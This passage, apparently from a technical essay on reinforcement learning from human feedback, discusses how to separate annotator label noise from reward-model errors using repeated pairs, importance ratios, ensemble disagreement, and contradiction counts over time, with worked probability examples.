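Asking about the same pairs in every round shows whether the annotators have changed. If the underlying preferences on those pairs stay the same, the recorded margin 2s − 1 changes only with the annotators' reliability. If the recorded share s falls from 0.74 to 0.62, the margin halves from 0.48 to 0.24, so 1 − 2ε must have halved. The labels can't distinguish a flip rate that rose from 10% to 30% from one that rose from 20% to 35%. Carelessness that flips labels at the same rate on every pair would shrink all the margins by the same proportion, whereas a change in taste would probably affect some pairs more than others. The repeated pairs can't reveal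 mistakes that only new outputs provoke, and annotators may recognise these pairs and take more care with them.

The probability ratios behind importance weights can be computed without labels. A high ratio for an output means the reward model may have seen few outputs like it, so developers could filter strictly where the ratio is near 1 and cautiously where it is high. However, the ratio for a long text can be enormous even if only the style has changed. If the new outputs confuse both the reward model and the annotators, the ratio also can't be used to tell which of them is wrong.

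Disagreement among several reward models is another warning that doesn't depend on the disputed label, but agreement is less useful. If three models each misrank 40% of new pairs and their errors are independent, they are still wrong on 23% of the pairs where all three agree. Models trained on the same data tend to have the same gaps, so the true figure could be as high as 40%. The models may also disagree on a pair just because its two outputs are nearly equal.

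Persistence over time can separate random mistakes from systematic ones. Khan and Sadaoui note that a new pattern must remain stable for a while before a detector can distinguish it from noise. Suppose annotators compare a new style with the old one in 20 pairs and flip 20% of the labels at random. About 4 labels contradict the reward model if it ranks the styles correctly, and about 16 do if it ranks them incorrectly. The chance of at least 10 contradictions is 0.3% in the first case and 99.9% in the second. In the second case, a filter that examines each label separately would discard the 16 correct labels and keep the 4 wrong ones, but counting contradictions across the whole group would reveal the model's error.

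To count contradictions this way, developers have to keep the discarded labels and know which outputs belong together. They also have to wait, and meanwhile the policy trains on the wrong rewards and may stop producing the new style. If annotators regularly mistake a confident answer for a correct one, their labels will contradict an accurate reward model just as persistently as correct labels contradict an inaccurate one.
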